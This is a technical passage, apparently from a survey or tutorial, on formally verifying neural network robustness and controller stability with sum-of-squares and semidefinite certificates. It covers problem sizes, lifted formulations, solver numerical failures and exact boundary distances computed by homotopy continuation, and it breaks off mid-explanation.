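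Running times suggest a limit at the same place in the table. In *A practical, fast method for solving sum-of-squares problems for very large polynomials*, Keren, Osadchy and Poranne (2024) timed an interior-point solver on dense polynomials of degree 4. Their largest case had 30 variables, 40,920 coefficients and a Gram matrix of side 465. Setting up the problem took more than four days, and solving it took about two and a half hours. They found no published result for general dense quartics with more variables. Three layers of squares on ten inputs give 43,758 equations and a matrix of side 1,001, slightly past that case. So with ten inputs, two hidden layers are easy, three are at the limit, and four are well beyond it.

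Keren and colleagues then solved much larger problems with a different method. They write the Gram matrix as PPᵀ, which is positive semidefinite for any P, and adjust P by gradient descent until the coefficients match those of the polynomial. This makes the problem nonconvex, but gradient descent reached a correct solution in all their tests. The largest test, a quartic in 100 variables with 4,421,275 coefficients and a 5,050 × 5,050 Gram matrix, took about 42 hours on a laptop.

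That is close to the number of equations in the fourth row, but the fourth row's Gram matrix has about 75 times as many entries. The tests were also easier than verification, because each involved decomposing a polynomial built to be a sum of squares, with no region and no bound to maximise. The coefficients matched only to a relative error of about 10⁻⁸, so a proof would still need the rounding step described earlier. If the descent fails to find a decomposition, one may still exist.

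These sizes are all minimums, because D/2 is the lowest order at which a certificate can exist. The triangle network of the previous section needed one order more. For three layers of squares on ten inputs, one more order means a matrix of side 3,003 and 184,756 equations. Two layers of cubes on ten inputs already need a problem of this size at their lowest order, because their degree is 9 and D/2 rounds up to 5.

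The number of inputs matters as much as the depth. MNIST images of handwritten digits have 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. A network with one hidden layer of squares then needs a matrix of side 785. With two layers, the side is 308,505, so the matrix alone takes 761 GB in double precision, and there are almost 16 billion equations. With two inputs, even five layers need only side 153 and 561 equations. Each further layer of squares multiplies the side by a factor that approaches 2ⁿ as the network gets deeper, which is 4 for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. At a fixed depth, the side grows roughly as n to the power D/2. The expanded form is therefore practical for deep networks with very few inputs and for shallow networks with many, but not for deep networks with many inputs.

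### Large numbers at high degree

High degree can also cause numerical overflow and underflow, regardless of the number of monomials. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, just beyond the largest number that double precision can hold. Squaring ½ eleven times gives 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, which double precision rounds to zero. When D is large, D-th powers stay within range only for numbers close to 1 in absolute value.

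Chebyshev polynomials avoid this. The m-th one satisfies Tₘ(cos θ) = cos mθ, so it maps [−1, 1] into itself. Also, T_a(T_b(x)) = T_{ab}(x), because both sides equal cos(abθ) at x = cos θ. A chain of s single-neuron layers with activation T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 therefore computes T_D with D = 2ˢ. If the input is in [−1, 1], every intermediate value is too, at any depth. The same holds in a wider network if the absolute values of each neuron's weights and bias add up to at most 1.

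Composing layers multiplies their degrees. If each layer applies the Chebyshev polynomial T₂(x) = 2x² − 1, two layers give T₂(T₂(x)) = 8x⁴ − 8x² + 1, and five give T₃₂. The leading coefficient of T_D is 2ᴰ⁻¹, which is 2,147,483,648 for T₃₂. The absolute values of the coefficients of T₃₂ add up to about 8.9 × 10¹¹, but when x is just below 1, the terms cancel to a number no larger than 1 in absolute value. Evaluating T₃₂ there from its monomial coefficients can therefore lose about 12 of the 16 digits of double precision. Evaluating the five layers one after another avoids these large coefficients.

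The same example shows how the choice of basis affects a certificate. The double-angle formula gives

1 + T_D = 2(T_D/₂)²,

where the index on the right is D/2. This is an SOS certificate that T_D is at least −1 everywhere. For D = 32 its order is 16, the lowest possible, and its Gram matrix is 17 × 17. If the rows stand for T₀, T₁, …, T₁₆, the matrix has a single nonzero entry, a 2 in the last corner. If they stand for 1, x, …, x¹⁶, the same certificate has entries as large as 9 × 10¹⁰, which is much less comfortable for a numerical solver.

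However, both matrices are 17 × 17. A change of basis multiplies the Gram matrix by a fixed invertible matrix on one side and by its transpose on the other, which changes neither its size nor whether it is positive semidefinite. The number of equations is also the same in every basis, because it is the dimension of the space of polynomials of degree up to 2k. A better basis therefore makes the numbers easier to handle but does not change the size of the certificate.

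Small programs can also fail numerically. Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, compared two widely used double-precision solvers, CSDP and MOSEK, with one that uses extended precision. One of his three test problems is Stengle's example from the previous section, whose minimum is 0. Its exact bound at order 11 is −1/99, or about −0.0101. The double-precision solvers returned values between −0.0150 and −0.0165, although the matrix has only 12 rows. Their bounds approached zero smoothly as the order rose, but at the wrong rate, so the error would not have been apparent from a plot. Some of the other solvers Kočvara tried reported success with a wrong value. On all three problems, each with one or two variables, the double-precision results were noticeably wrong by about order 9, and on one of them by order 6.

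Most of these errors made the bound too low, which can stop a verifier from finding a certificate but does not make it unsound. However, on a two-variable problem whose minimum is 0, one of the two values that CSDP reported for the lower bound at order 30 was +1.8 × 10⁻⁷. A verifier that relied on this value would have wrongly certified that the function is always positive.

Kočvara chose problems that violate the usual conditions for reaching the exact minimum at a finite order, so an ordinary margin may well behave better. But with five layers of squares and two inputs, the lowest possible relaxation order is already 16. The semidefinite program is tiny by the counts above, but anyone who solves it should use extended precision, or at least check the resulting identity in exact arithmetic.

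### Does it help that the polynomial comes from a network?

A network with ten inputs, five hidden layers of ten squaring neurons, ten outputs and no biases has 600 weights. Each of its scores is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 32 with 350,343,565 coefficients. The 600 weights determine all of these coefficients, so they cannot be arbitrary, and it seems wasteful to treat them as arbitrary in the size tables.

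Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, studied the set of polynomials that a given architecture can express with zero biases and activation xᵈ, and proposed the dimension of this set as a measure of the architecture's expressive power. *The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (2025) calls the dimension a sharper measure of capacity than the number of weights. The dimension is smaller than the number of weights because different weights can give the same function. For example, multiplying all the weights into a hidden neuron by t and dividing all the weights out of it by tᵈ leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden neuron therefore removes one degree of freedom, so the dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons.

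For the example, the bound is 600 − 50 = 550. Finkel and colleagues proved that the dimension equals this bound whenever all layers, including input and output, have the same width of at least 2 and the activation degree is above 1. The ten scores together have about 3.5 billion coefficients, so the network's polynomials form a 550-dimensional set in a space of about 3.5 billion dimensions.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input, are even more restricted. Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn (2025), in *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks*, proved that the dimension grows only linearly with the number of layers, while the degree of the polynomials grows exponentially. In their model, a network with five hidden layers of squares and filters of three weights has 18 weights, and the dimension is 13.

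The premise of the objection is correct for most deep networks, but the set of polynomials such a network can express is curved and does not lie in any smaller linear subspace. Every architecture can express the D-th power of any weighted sum of the inputs, since one active neuron per layer is enough, and these powers span the whole space of homogeneous polynomials of degree D. Kileel and colleagues use this fact to prove that the set is never convex when its dimension is lower than that of the whole space. For verification, it means that no coefficient is zero for every choice of weights. For generic weights, every coefficient is therefore nonzero, and the expanded margin has no missing monomials to exploit.

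The relations that network polynomials satisfy are nonlinear, so they don't confine the polynomials to a smaller subspace, which a semidefinite program could use because its equations are linear. Kileel and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two squaring neurons and three outputs. Each output is a combination of the same two squares, so the three quadratics are linearly dependent and the 3 × 3 determinant of their coefficients is zero. This condition is a cubic equation in the nine coefficients. In a verification problem, those coefficients are fixed numbers on one side of the program's equations, so knowing that their determinant is zero removes no equation and no row of the Gram matrix. The squares in the certificate are unknown polynomials, and the network need not be able to express them.

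Some architectures can express every homogeneous polynomial of their degree. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) notes that one hidden layer of n squaring neurons can express every homogeneous quadratic in n variables. *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks* (Dao and Rodriguez, 2026) gives a deep example with two inputs, one output and five hidden layers of squaring neurons, of widths 3, 3, 4, 4 and 2. The set of polynomials it can express has full dimension among the homogeneous polynomials of degree 32, which have 33 coefficients, while the network has 53 weights. It may still miss some of these polynomials, but by a theorem of Kileel and colleagues, doubling the hidden widths to 6, 6, 8, 8 and 4 is enough to express all of them. A method that could verify every network with the doubled widths would have to handle every homogeneous polynomial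 of degree 32 in two variables.

Networks of realistic size do not reach full dimension. With ten inputs, one output and degree 32, doing so would take at least 350 million weights. Kileel and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently deep network with n inputs cannot reach full dimension if any hidden layer has 2n − 2 or fewer neurons, however wide the other layers are.

A low-dimensional set, such as the 550-dimensional one above, does not guarantee an easier problem by other measures either. Alexandr and colleagues proved that if every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a network with generic weights has a decision boundary with the same Euclidean distance degree as a generic polynomial of degree D. This degree is a count of critical points, which a later section explains.

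If the first hidden layer has h neurons and h is smaller than n, the margin depends on the input only through h weighted sums, so after a rotation of the input space it is a polynomial in h variables. The projection of a ball onto those h coordinates is a ball of the same radius, so the verification problem reduces exactly from n variables to h. For MNIST images and two layers of squares, a first layer of 10 neurons reduces the side of the Gram matrix from 308,505 to 66. A first layer of 100 neurons gives side 5,151 and 4.6 million equations, about the size of the largest problem that Keren and colleagues solved. Over a box the gain is smaller, because the projection of a box is a polytope that can have very many faces.

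Multiplying out the polynomial also hides other useful structure. The neuron at the start of this section computes (h₂ − h₁ − 1)², which is never negative, but a solver given its twelve expanded terms has to search over 6 × 6 matrices to establish that. If the last hidden layer squares its inputs and all the weights from it to the margin are nonnegative, the margin is a sum of squares plus a constant, whatever the depth. With five layers and ten inputs, one can still see this from the weights, while the expanded problem has a Gram matrix with 5.3 million rows. Most margins have weights of both signs and can't be certified this way, but they still have a short description in terms of their neurons. A solver can use that description only if the neurons remain in the problem as variables.

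## Keeping the layers as separate equations

A verifier can keep the neurons in the problem by giving each one a variable of its own. A neuron that raises the weighted sum w·x + b to the power d then contributes one equation,

h = (w·x + b)ᵈ,

and the neurons in the next layer contribute equations of the same kind, with the h's in place of the x's. However deep the network is, no equation has a degree above d, and the margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's variables. This is the lifted form. Verifiers usually also give each new variable a lower and an upper bound, which they compute beforehand by interval arithmetic (a later section explains how).

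Certificates keep their earlier shape, with one kind of term added. Let e be the left side of a neuron's equation minus the right side. It is zero whenever the variables hold values that the network really computes, so an identity may include e times any polynomial p, whatever the sign of p:

margin − γ = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … + p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

The g's now include the bounds on the neurons, and at relaxation order k the new terms also have degree at most 2k.

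### The same proof at half the degree

Take a network with one input and two neurons in a chain. The first neuron squares x, the second subtracts 2 from the result and squares again, and the margin is the second neuron's value minus ½. On the interval from −1 to 1, the margin (x² − 2)² − ½ has its minimum, ½, at both ends. In expanded form, the identity

x⁴ − 4x² + 3.5 = ½ + 2(1 − x²) + (1 − x²)²

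proves this, because 1 − x² is nonnegative on the interval. It is a certificate of degree 4. Now write h for x². The margin becomes (h − 2)² − ½, and the same proof reads

(h − 2)² − ½ = ½ + 2(1 − h) + (1 − h)²,

which has degree 2. The inequality 1 − h ≥ 0 follows from the constraint on x and the neuron's equation, since 1 − h = (1 − x²) − (h − x²). The second neuron needs no variable, because the margin is already quadratic in h. In the same way, any network of squares needs variables only for the layers before the last.

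The lower degree does not shrink the Gram matrix in this small example, but it can in deeper networks. Here both matrices are 3 × 3, with rows for 1, x and x² in one and for 1, x and h in the other. For the chain of five Chebyshev layers in the previous section, the certificate 1 + T₃₂ = 2T₁₆² needed a 17 × 17 matrix. In lifted form it is 2h₄², where h₄ is the fourth neuron's value, and the matrix is 6 × 6, with rows for 1, x and the first four neurons.

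### Lifted certificates as compressed certificates

Putting x² back in place of h turns the degree-2 proof into the degree-4 proof, and the same step works for any lifted certificate. When we replace each variable with the polynomial in the input that its neuron computes, the terms p·e become zero, squares stay squares, and the bounds on neurons become inequalities in the input that hold throughout the region. The result is a certificate for the expanded margin, usually of high degree. So a large enough certificate in the input alone can prove anything the lifted form can, but some very large certificates can be written compactly in lifted form.

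The converse also holds if the order is unlimited. The lifted and expanded margins differ only by multiples of the layer equations. For example, if the layer equation is h − x² = 0, then h² and x⁴ differ by (h + x²)(h − x²). Adding those multiples to a certificate in the input variables gives a lifted certificate.

At a fixed order, though, the lifted form misses many certificates. For a network with ten inputs and five layers of ten squaring neurons, the expanded problem at its lowest order allows the square of any polynomial of degree up to 16. These polynomials form a space of 5,311,735 dimensions. Order 1 of the lifted problem allows only squares of weighted sums of 51 functions: the constant 1, the ten inputs and the 40 neurons in the first four layers. The fourth-layer neurons have degree 16, so the certificates reach degree 32, but only by combining the particular functions that the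 network computes.

Those functions may not include the ones a proof needs. For example, suppose a network has two inputs between −1 and 1, a first layer that computes h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂², and a second layer that squares h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. A quarter of the difference between the two second-layer values is h₁h₂. If the margin is h₁h₂ + 0.1, its expanded form is (x₁x₂)² + 0.1, which is clearly at least 0.1. But at order 1 of the lifted form, the available functions are only 1, x₁, x₂, h₁ and h₂, which do not include the product x₁x₂.

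In fact, order 1 gives no finite lower bound here from the equations and the input constraints alone. The Gram matrix would need ½ in the entry for h₁ and h₂ but 0 in both of their diagonal entries, and no such matrix is positive semidefinite. Adding the bounds 0 ≤ h ≤ 1 as linear inequalities does not help, because their multipliers can only be constants at this order. Written as the quadratic inequality h(1 − h) ≥ 0, the bounds do help:

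h₁h₂ + ⅛ = ½(h₁ + h₂ − ½)² + ½h₁(1 − h₁) + ½h₂(1 − h₂).

This shows that h₁h₂ is at least −⅛, and order 1 cannot prove a higher bound. The order-1 conditions allow h₁ and h₂ to have averages of ¼, average squares of ¼ and an average product of −⅛, although real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a negative average product. The bound on the margin is therefore −0.025, so the input is not certified.

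One fix is to move to order 2, where the product x₁x₂ is available and the expanded proof works. Another, which takes less computation, is to stay at order 1 and add the inequality h₁h₂ ≥ 0. This inequality is redundant because it is the product of two inequalities that already hold, but adding it makes order 1 exact.

### Splitting the problem into blocks

The lifted problem has more variables than the expanded one, with 50 instead of 10 for the five-layer network above. At order 2, a Gram matrix covering all 50 has side 1,326, with 316,251 equations for the coefficients. However, each neuron's equation involves only that neuron and the layer before it, so a solver can break the matrix into smaller ones.

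The pieces can be found from a graph that has a vertex for each variable and an edge between any two variables that occur together in an equation, in an inequality or in a product in the margin. In optimisation, this pattern is called correlative sparsity. In a layered network, the variables in two neighbouring layers form a clique, meaning that they are all joined to one another, and layers further apart are not joined. Such a graph is chordal, which means that every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle.

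If a positive semidefinite matrix has zeros wherever a chordal graph has no edge, it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only one clique of the graph. For example, in a chain of three variables x, h and y, the quadratic x² + 2xh + 2h² + 2hy + y² has no xy term and splits into (x + h)² + (h + y)². Keeping the layers separate therefore lets the solver look for several small matrices that overlap in a layer instead of one large matrix.

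Newton and Papachristodoulou built their verifier on this structure, which also restricts which extra constraints are practical to add. They mention slope constraints, which limit how differently two neurons can respond to a difference in their inputs, but leave them out because they link neurons in distant layers and their number grows with the square of the number of neurons.

For ten inputs and layers of ten squaring neurons, two neighbouring layers have 20 variables. The matrix sides compare as follows:

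| Hidden layers | Expanded form, lowest order | Lifted form, order 1 | Lifted form, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | one block of 21 | one block of 231 |
| 3 | 1,001 | two blocks of 21 | two blocks of 231 |
| 4 | 43,758 | three blocks of 21 | three blocks of 231 |
| 5 | 5,311,735 | four blocks of 21 | four blocks of 231 |

At order 2, the five-layer problem has 39,501 equations, compared with 1.47 billion in expanded form. Each further layer adds one block and 9,625 equations, so the problem grows roughly linearly with depth instead of becoming unmanageable as it did in expanded form.

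Width then becomes the obstacle. With 784 inputs and a first layer of 100 neurons, a block has 884 variables, and at order 2 its side is 392,055, compared with 308,505 for the expanded form of two layers of squares. If the region is a ball, rotating the input first, as in the previous section, leaves 100 inputs. This reduces the block's side to 20,301, but the expanded form then needs only 5,151. The block of side 20,301 still comes with about 70 million equations, so only order 1 is realistic for image classifiers. At that order, the block for 884 variables has side 885.

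Order 1 requires equations of degree 2, so it handles square activations directly. A cubic neuron h = t³ needs two equations, p = t² and h = pt, which add the variable p. Higher powers split the same way.

Splitting into blocks can also weaken the bound, because it excludes products of variables from distant layers. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* that the bounds with and without blocks are equal at order 1. At higher orders the block version may be weaker, but it still converges to the exact minimum if each block includes a constraint that confines its variables to a ball. Bounds on the neurons supply such a constraint.

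### How high the order must be

Over a ball, order 1 is enough for one layer of squares, by the S-lemma. With two layers, no fixed order is always enough unless P equals NP. The reason is a theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965. Given a graph, the first layer can compute hᵢ = xᵢ² for each vertex i. If x lies in the unit ball around the origin, the h's are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. By the theorem, the maximum of the sum of 2hᵢhⱼ over all edges is then 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the graph's largest clique. A second layer of squares can compute this sum, since each product is a difference of two squares.

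Let the margin be c minus that sum, with c = 1 − 1/(k − ½) for a whole number k ≥ 2. The margin is positive throughout the ball exactly when the graph has no clique of k vertices, and deciding this is NP-hard. As with maximum cut, an order that was exact for every two-layer network would therefore solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

Proofs that a low order suffices cover only narrow cases. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, consider one layer of ReLU neurons over a box. They set aside the neurons whose pre-activation never changes sign on the box, since those are linear or zero. They then connect two of the remaining neurons if they share an input. Earlier work had proved semidefinite relaxations exact when there are no such connections, because the problem then splits into a separate problem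 for each neuron.

The new theorem allows each undecided neuron to share inputs with at most one other. Two neurons that share inputs must depend on them through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor. Each neuron's private inputs must also be able to switch it on or off, whatever the values of the shared inputs. Under these conditions and a further one on the quantity being maximised, the order-2 relaxation with one block per pair gives the exact answer.

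An ordinary fully connected layer violates this condition with as few as three undecided neurons, because they all share every input. The S-lemma's guarantee for squares over a ball has no such restriction.

Yang and colleagues studied deeper networks with the sign activation, which outputs −1 or 1. They proved that for any such network with at least two hidden layers, order 1 gives a worse bound than a plain linear program on some linear function of the neurons. Order 2 is never worse than the linear program, but it is too large for networks with many inputs. Their remedy, which also worked for h₁h₂ above, is to add redundant inequalities, each a product of two that already hold. They prove that order 1 is then never worse than the linear program.

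### Semidefinite verifiers for other activations

The lifted form accepts any semialgebraic activation, meaning one that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. An earlier section gave the three conditions for a ReLU. The sign activation a = sign(t) needs two, a² = 1 and at ≥ 0. Most of the experimental evidence about lifted certificates comes from networks with such activations. The tests below use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and sign activations, and Newton and Papachristodoulou leave other activations to future work. The sizes reached in these tests are therefore only a rough guide to what a polynomial network would allow.

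Newton and Papachristodoulou tested random networks on a four-core machine with 16 GB of memory, increasing the network size until solving took more than 1,000 seconds. For ReLU networks with 100 layers, the version of their method without blocks hit this limit after only two neurons per layer. The version with blocks handled larger networks and scaled better than DeepSDP, an earlier semidefinite verifier. They also compared accuracy on a network with two inputs and eight layers of eight ReLU neurons. With the lowest-order multipliers, the bounds were the same as DeepSDP's. Multipliers of degree 2 gave almost exact bounds but took much longer to compute, and they already scaled poorly at eight neurons per layer, as the block sizes above would suggest.

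Yang and colleagues tested sign networks of a more practical size, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons. They used the tightened order 1 on the first 100 test images of MNIST. When each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, the linear program certified one image and the semidefinite program 21, in about 11 seconds each. An exact solver proved 50 images robust and found 15 that were not, but needed 252 seconds on average. For the largest balls tested on the same network, the semidefinite program certified 13 images in 34 seconds each. The exact solver, limited to 600 seconds per image, proved only six robust.

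Part of this efficiency depends on the activation. None of Yang and colleagues' constraints for a box multiplies two inputs together, so each block needs only the 500 neurons of a hidden layer and one variable from a neighbouring layer. The number of inputs affects how many blocks there are, but not their size. With a squaring neuron, however, (w·x)² contains the product of every pair of inputs with nonzero weights, so its block has to include all of those inputs.

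### Numerical failure in deep networks

A solver can fail even when the blocks are small. Interior-point solvers move through the interior of the set of feasible matrices, so some matrix must satisfy every condition and have only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that for ReLU networks this interior tends to disappear as layers are added.

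They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST images, which they shrank to 5 × 5 pixels to make 512-bit arithmetic practical. For each verification problem, they computed how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. This maximum averaged about 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers and 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. From ten layers on, it was zero to within numerical error. The solver finished 98% of the problems with eight layers, 18% with ten and none with sixteen.

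Much of the trouble came from the bounds on hidden neurons, which earlier verifiers had routinely included. If a neuron's upper bound is zero, for example, the bounds force its diagonal entry in the matrix to be zero, and a matrix with a zero on its diagonal cannot have only positive eigenvalues. On full-size images and with ordinary precision, an earlier formulation with bounds solved 14% of the ten-layer problems and none of the twelve-layer ones. Ueda and colleagues removed the bounds on hidden neurons and solved all problems with up to twelve layers, and 66% of those with sixteen. Removing these bounds worsened the bounds on the margin only slightly.

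This remedy does not work for squaring neurons at order 1. A ReLU neuron satisfies φ² = φt, where t is its weighted sum, so the average of φ² is at most the average of t². Each layer therefore limits the size of the next layer's values, even without bounds. A squaring neuron satisfies h = t², which limits the average of h but, at order 1, does not limit the average of h². In the example with the margin h₁h₂ + 0.1, removing the bounds on h₁ and h₂ leaves no finite bound on the margin.

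Squares are easier in another respect, because the order-1 relaxation usually has a strictly feasible point. Averaging over random points of the region gives a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, unless some neuron's value is a weighted sum of the other neurons' values, the inputs and a constant. Repeated squaring can still make some of these eigenvalues tiny. At order 2, no strictly feasible point exists if the solver uses the full list of monomials, because that list contains both h and the terms of t², and the neuron's equation h = t² makes them linearly dependent. Dropping one monomial for each equation fixes this. With ten squaring neurons and ten inputs, it reduces the matrix block from 231 rows to 221.

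### Using semidefinite bounds without a large matrix

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of full semidefinite verifiers at about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers. Its method drops the large matrix but keeps one consequence of it. The method starts from linear bound propagation, which encloses each activation between straight lines and passes the resulting bounds through the layers.

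That technique handles boxes well but does poorly on balls, because it first replaces the ball with the smallest box around it, whose corners are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface. Chiu and colleagues keep the slopes of the linear bound and improve its constant term using a semidefinite relaxation of the ball. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the disc of radius 1, ordinary propagation gives the lower bound −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 1. Their method improves this to −½x₁ − ½x₂ − 0.71, which to two decimal places has the largest valid constant for these slopes.

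The semidefinite program behind this has a closed-form solution except for one number per layer, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent. That number is the multiplier of the ball's constraint, so it has the same role as y in the S-lemma. For a layer of squares, the analogous step would be exact because the best constant for given slopes is the minimum of a quadratic over a ball.

The largest network that Chiu and colleagues tested has 65,000 neurons and classifies CIFAR-10 images. For a ball of radius 8/255, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of 200 images, in 73 seconds each. Ordinary propagation with optimised slopes verified 2.5%. An attack showed that no method could verify more than 72.5%. Chiu and colleagues trained all their networks so that small changes to the input could change the output only a little, and even a crude bound based on this property verified 47.5%.

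The shortcut is faster but certifies fewer images on the one small MNIST network for which a full semidefinite verifier could finish. The full verifier certified 53% of the images, close to the 54% upper bound from the attack, and took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% and took 2.5 seconds per image.

### Networks that control a system

Engineers also use lifted certificates to check networks that control a machine. At every time step, the network reads the machine's state x and outputs a control u, and a known polynomial rule gives the next state. The controlled machine is stable if it returns to its resting state from every starting point, and if small disturbances stay small.

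The standard proof that the state x tends to zero uses a Lyapunov function V that is never negative and drops by at least ‖x‖² at every step. The sum of all future values of ‖x‖² is then at most the starting value of V, so x tends to zero. Both conditions on V are polynomial inequalities once each neuron has its own variable, and V may also depend on those variables. An SOS program can therefore search for V and a proof that it meets the conditions at the same time. A controller with polynomial activations fits this method directly, with one equation per neuron.

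Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, tried this on randomly generated linear systems with ReLU controllers, using only quadratic terms. Verification took 16 seconds on a laptop for a system with ten states and a controller of 30 layers of 20 neurons. It took 46 seconds for a system with 50 states but only a single layer of ten neurons in its controller. These times exclude problem setup, which took over two hours for some larger combinations, such as 20 states and 500 neurons. The method certified every stable system he generated.

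It cannot always do so. Korda also showed that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system with a ReLU controller, whether it is stable. No computable formula can therefore give the size of certificate that each stable system needs, because searching up to that size would decide the question. Robustness at a single input is an easier problem, because it concerns a fixed number of polynomial inequalities rather than an unlimited number of time steps. Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for real polynomials settles every such question in principle.

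SOS methods can also handle nonlinear systems without first approximating them. In *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) studied a Duffing oscillator, a spring whose restoring force includes a cubic term, controlled by a ReLU network with two layers of two neurons. They proved stability from every starting point with a Lyapunov function of degree 4. When they enclosed the cubic term between straight lines instead, they could prove stability only within a radius of 0.2.

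Many systems are stable only near their resting state, and conditions checked only there may not prove stability. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give the example of a state that doubles at every step, which is unstable. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it drops by at least x² at every step that starts between −½ and ½. The state still leaves that interval, so the proof also needs a region that the system never leaves. Earlier methods looked for this region in a separate second step. Detailleur and colleagues search for the region and V together, and enlarge the region by solving a sequence of semidefinite programs.

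They also replace two common activations with close algebraic substitutes. A smooth version of the ReLU satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ t and y(y − t) = c for a small positive c, and the ReLU itself satisfies the same conditions with c = 0. Their examples have only two states each. In one, the controller has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons plus two more to limit its output. Even at this size, the search for a stable region uses a selection of terms up to degree 6.

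## Exact distance to the decision boundary by algebraic geometry

Each certificate so far applies to a single radius. Alexandr and colleagues, whose network is the running example, compute the largest robust radius directly, as the distance from the input to the nearest point where two scores are equal. The equations for that point are polynomial, so algebraic geometry can count their solutions without solving them. Alexandr and colleagues propose this count as a measure of how hard a network is to verify.

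### Equations for the nearest point

Let ξ be the input and m the margin of its class over one rival. The margin is positive at ξ and must pass through zero to become negative, so the robust radius against this rival is the distance from ξ to the set where m = 0.

At the nearest point x of that set, the line from ξ to x meets the set at a right angle, because otherwise a small step along the set would lead closer to ξ. The gradient ∇m, the vector of partial derivatives, is also perpendicular to the set. The two directions are therefore parallel, and some number λ satisfies

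x − ξ + λ∇m(x) = 0 and m(x) = 0.

The first equation has n coordinates, so this is a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Its solutions are the critical points of the distance. They include the nearest point, points that are nearest only within their neighbourhood, and points that are not even locally nearest. The method finds all of them and compares their distances.

The equations can miss the nearest boundary point if the gradient is zero there. Take the margin x₂² − x₁³, which one hidden layer of cubes can compute, and the input (−1, 0), where the margin is 1. The nearest boundary point is the origin, at distance 1, where the boundary has a sharp tip. The gradient is zero there, and the system has solutions, but none are real. A program that took the absence of real solutions as proof of robustness would wrongly certify every radius. Almost every choice of output biases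 gives a boundary without such points, but a verifier should also solve m = 0 and ∇m = 0 together to check for them.

With more than two classes, a tie between the predicted class and a rival may not be on the decision boundary, because a third class may score higher than both. The full problem therefore has an inequality for every other class, which raises the number of unknowns from n + 1 to n + k − 1 for k classes. Alexandr and colleagues prove that a verifier can drop these inequalities if it solves the smaller problem for every rival and takes the shortest distance. Suppose x is the nearest tie between the predicted class and any rival, and some third class scores higher than the predicted class at x. The predicted class scores higher than that third class at ξ, so the two must tie somewhere on the line segment from ξ to x. That tie is closer to ξ than x is, which contradicts the assumption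 that x is the nearest.

### The running example

For the network of the earlier sections and the input (1, 0), put u = x₁ − 1 and v = x₂ again, so that

m = 8u² + 2uv − 3v² + 22u + 4v + 14.

The critical-point equations are then linear in u and v:

(1 + 16λ)u + 2λv = −22λ,
2λu + (1 − 6λ)v = −4λ.

Writing λ = μ/10 keeps the numbers small, and the solution is

u = (1.4μ² − 2.2μ)/(1 + μ − μ²), v = −(0.2μ² + 0.4μ)/(1 + μ − μ²).

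Substituting these into m = 0 and clearing the denominators leaves one equation in one unknown:

μ⁴ − 2μ³ − 6μ² + 22μ − 14 = 0.

It has four roots, two of them real.

| μ | Critical point (x₁, x₂) | Distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.885 | (0.228, −0.464) | 0.9006 |
| −2.990 | (−0.747, 0.054) | 1.748 |
| 2.053 ± 1.037i | two complex points | none |

Each of the boundary's two branches contains one of the real points, so the network is robust at (1, 0) for every radius below about 0.9006.

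Two exact calculations confirm these rounded numbers. At (0.2277, −0.464), which is less than 0.901 from the input, the margin is about −0.004. For radius 0.9, the S-lemma certificate works with the multiplier 5.65. The matrix of m − 5.65(0.81 − u² − v²) has rows (13.65, 1, 11), (1, 2.65, 2) and (11, 2, 9.4235), and its leading minors are all positive (13.65, 35.1725 and about 0.198). The multiplier comes from the root, since the best one at the critical radius is 1/(2λ) = 5/μ, about 5.648.

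### Homotopy continuation

For higher degrees, the first equations are no longer linear in x, and eliminating all but one unknown by hand is impractical. Alexandr and colleagues use homotopy continuation, a numerical method that starts from an easy system with known solutions and tracks each solution as the system is gradually changed into the hard one.

Call the target system F and the easy one G. The method solves

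γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z) = 0

as t goes from 0 to 1, where z stands for all the unknowns and γ is a random complex number. At t = 0 the solutions are those of G, and at t = 1 they are those of F.

The random number γ prevents paths from colliding. Suppose G is z² − 1 and F is z² + 1. With γ = 1 the mixture is z² − 1 + 2t, whose two roots move towards each other and meet at zero when t = ½, where a tracker cannot distinguish the two paths. With any γ that is not a real number, the roots move around each other in the complex plane and reach i and −i separately. In general, almost every γ keeps all the paths apart until t reaches 1.

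Following a path takes two alternating steps:

1. **Predict.** Differentiating the equation with respect to t gives a linear system for the direction in which the solution is moving. The tracker takes a short step in that direction.
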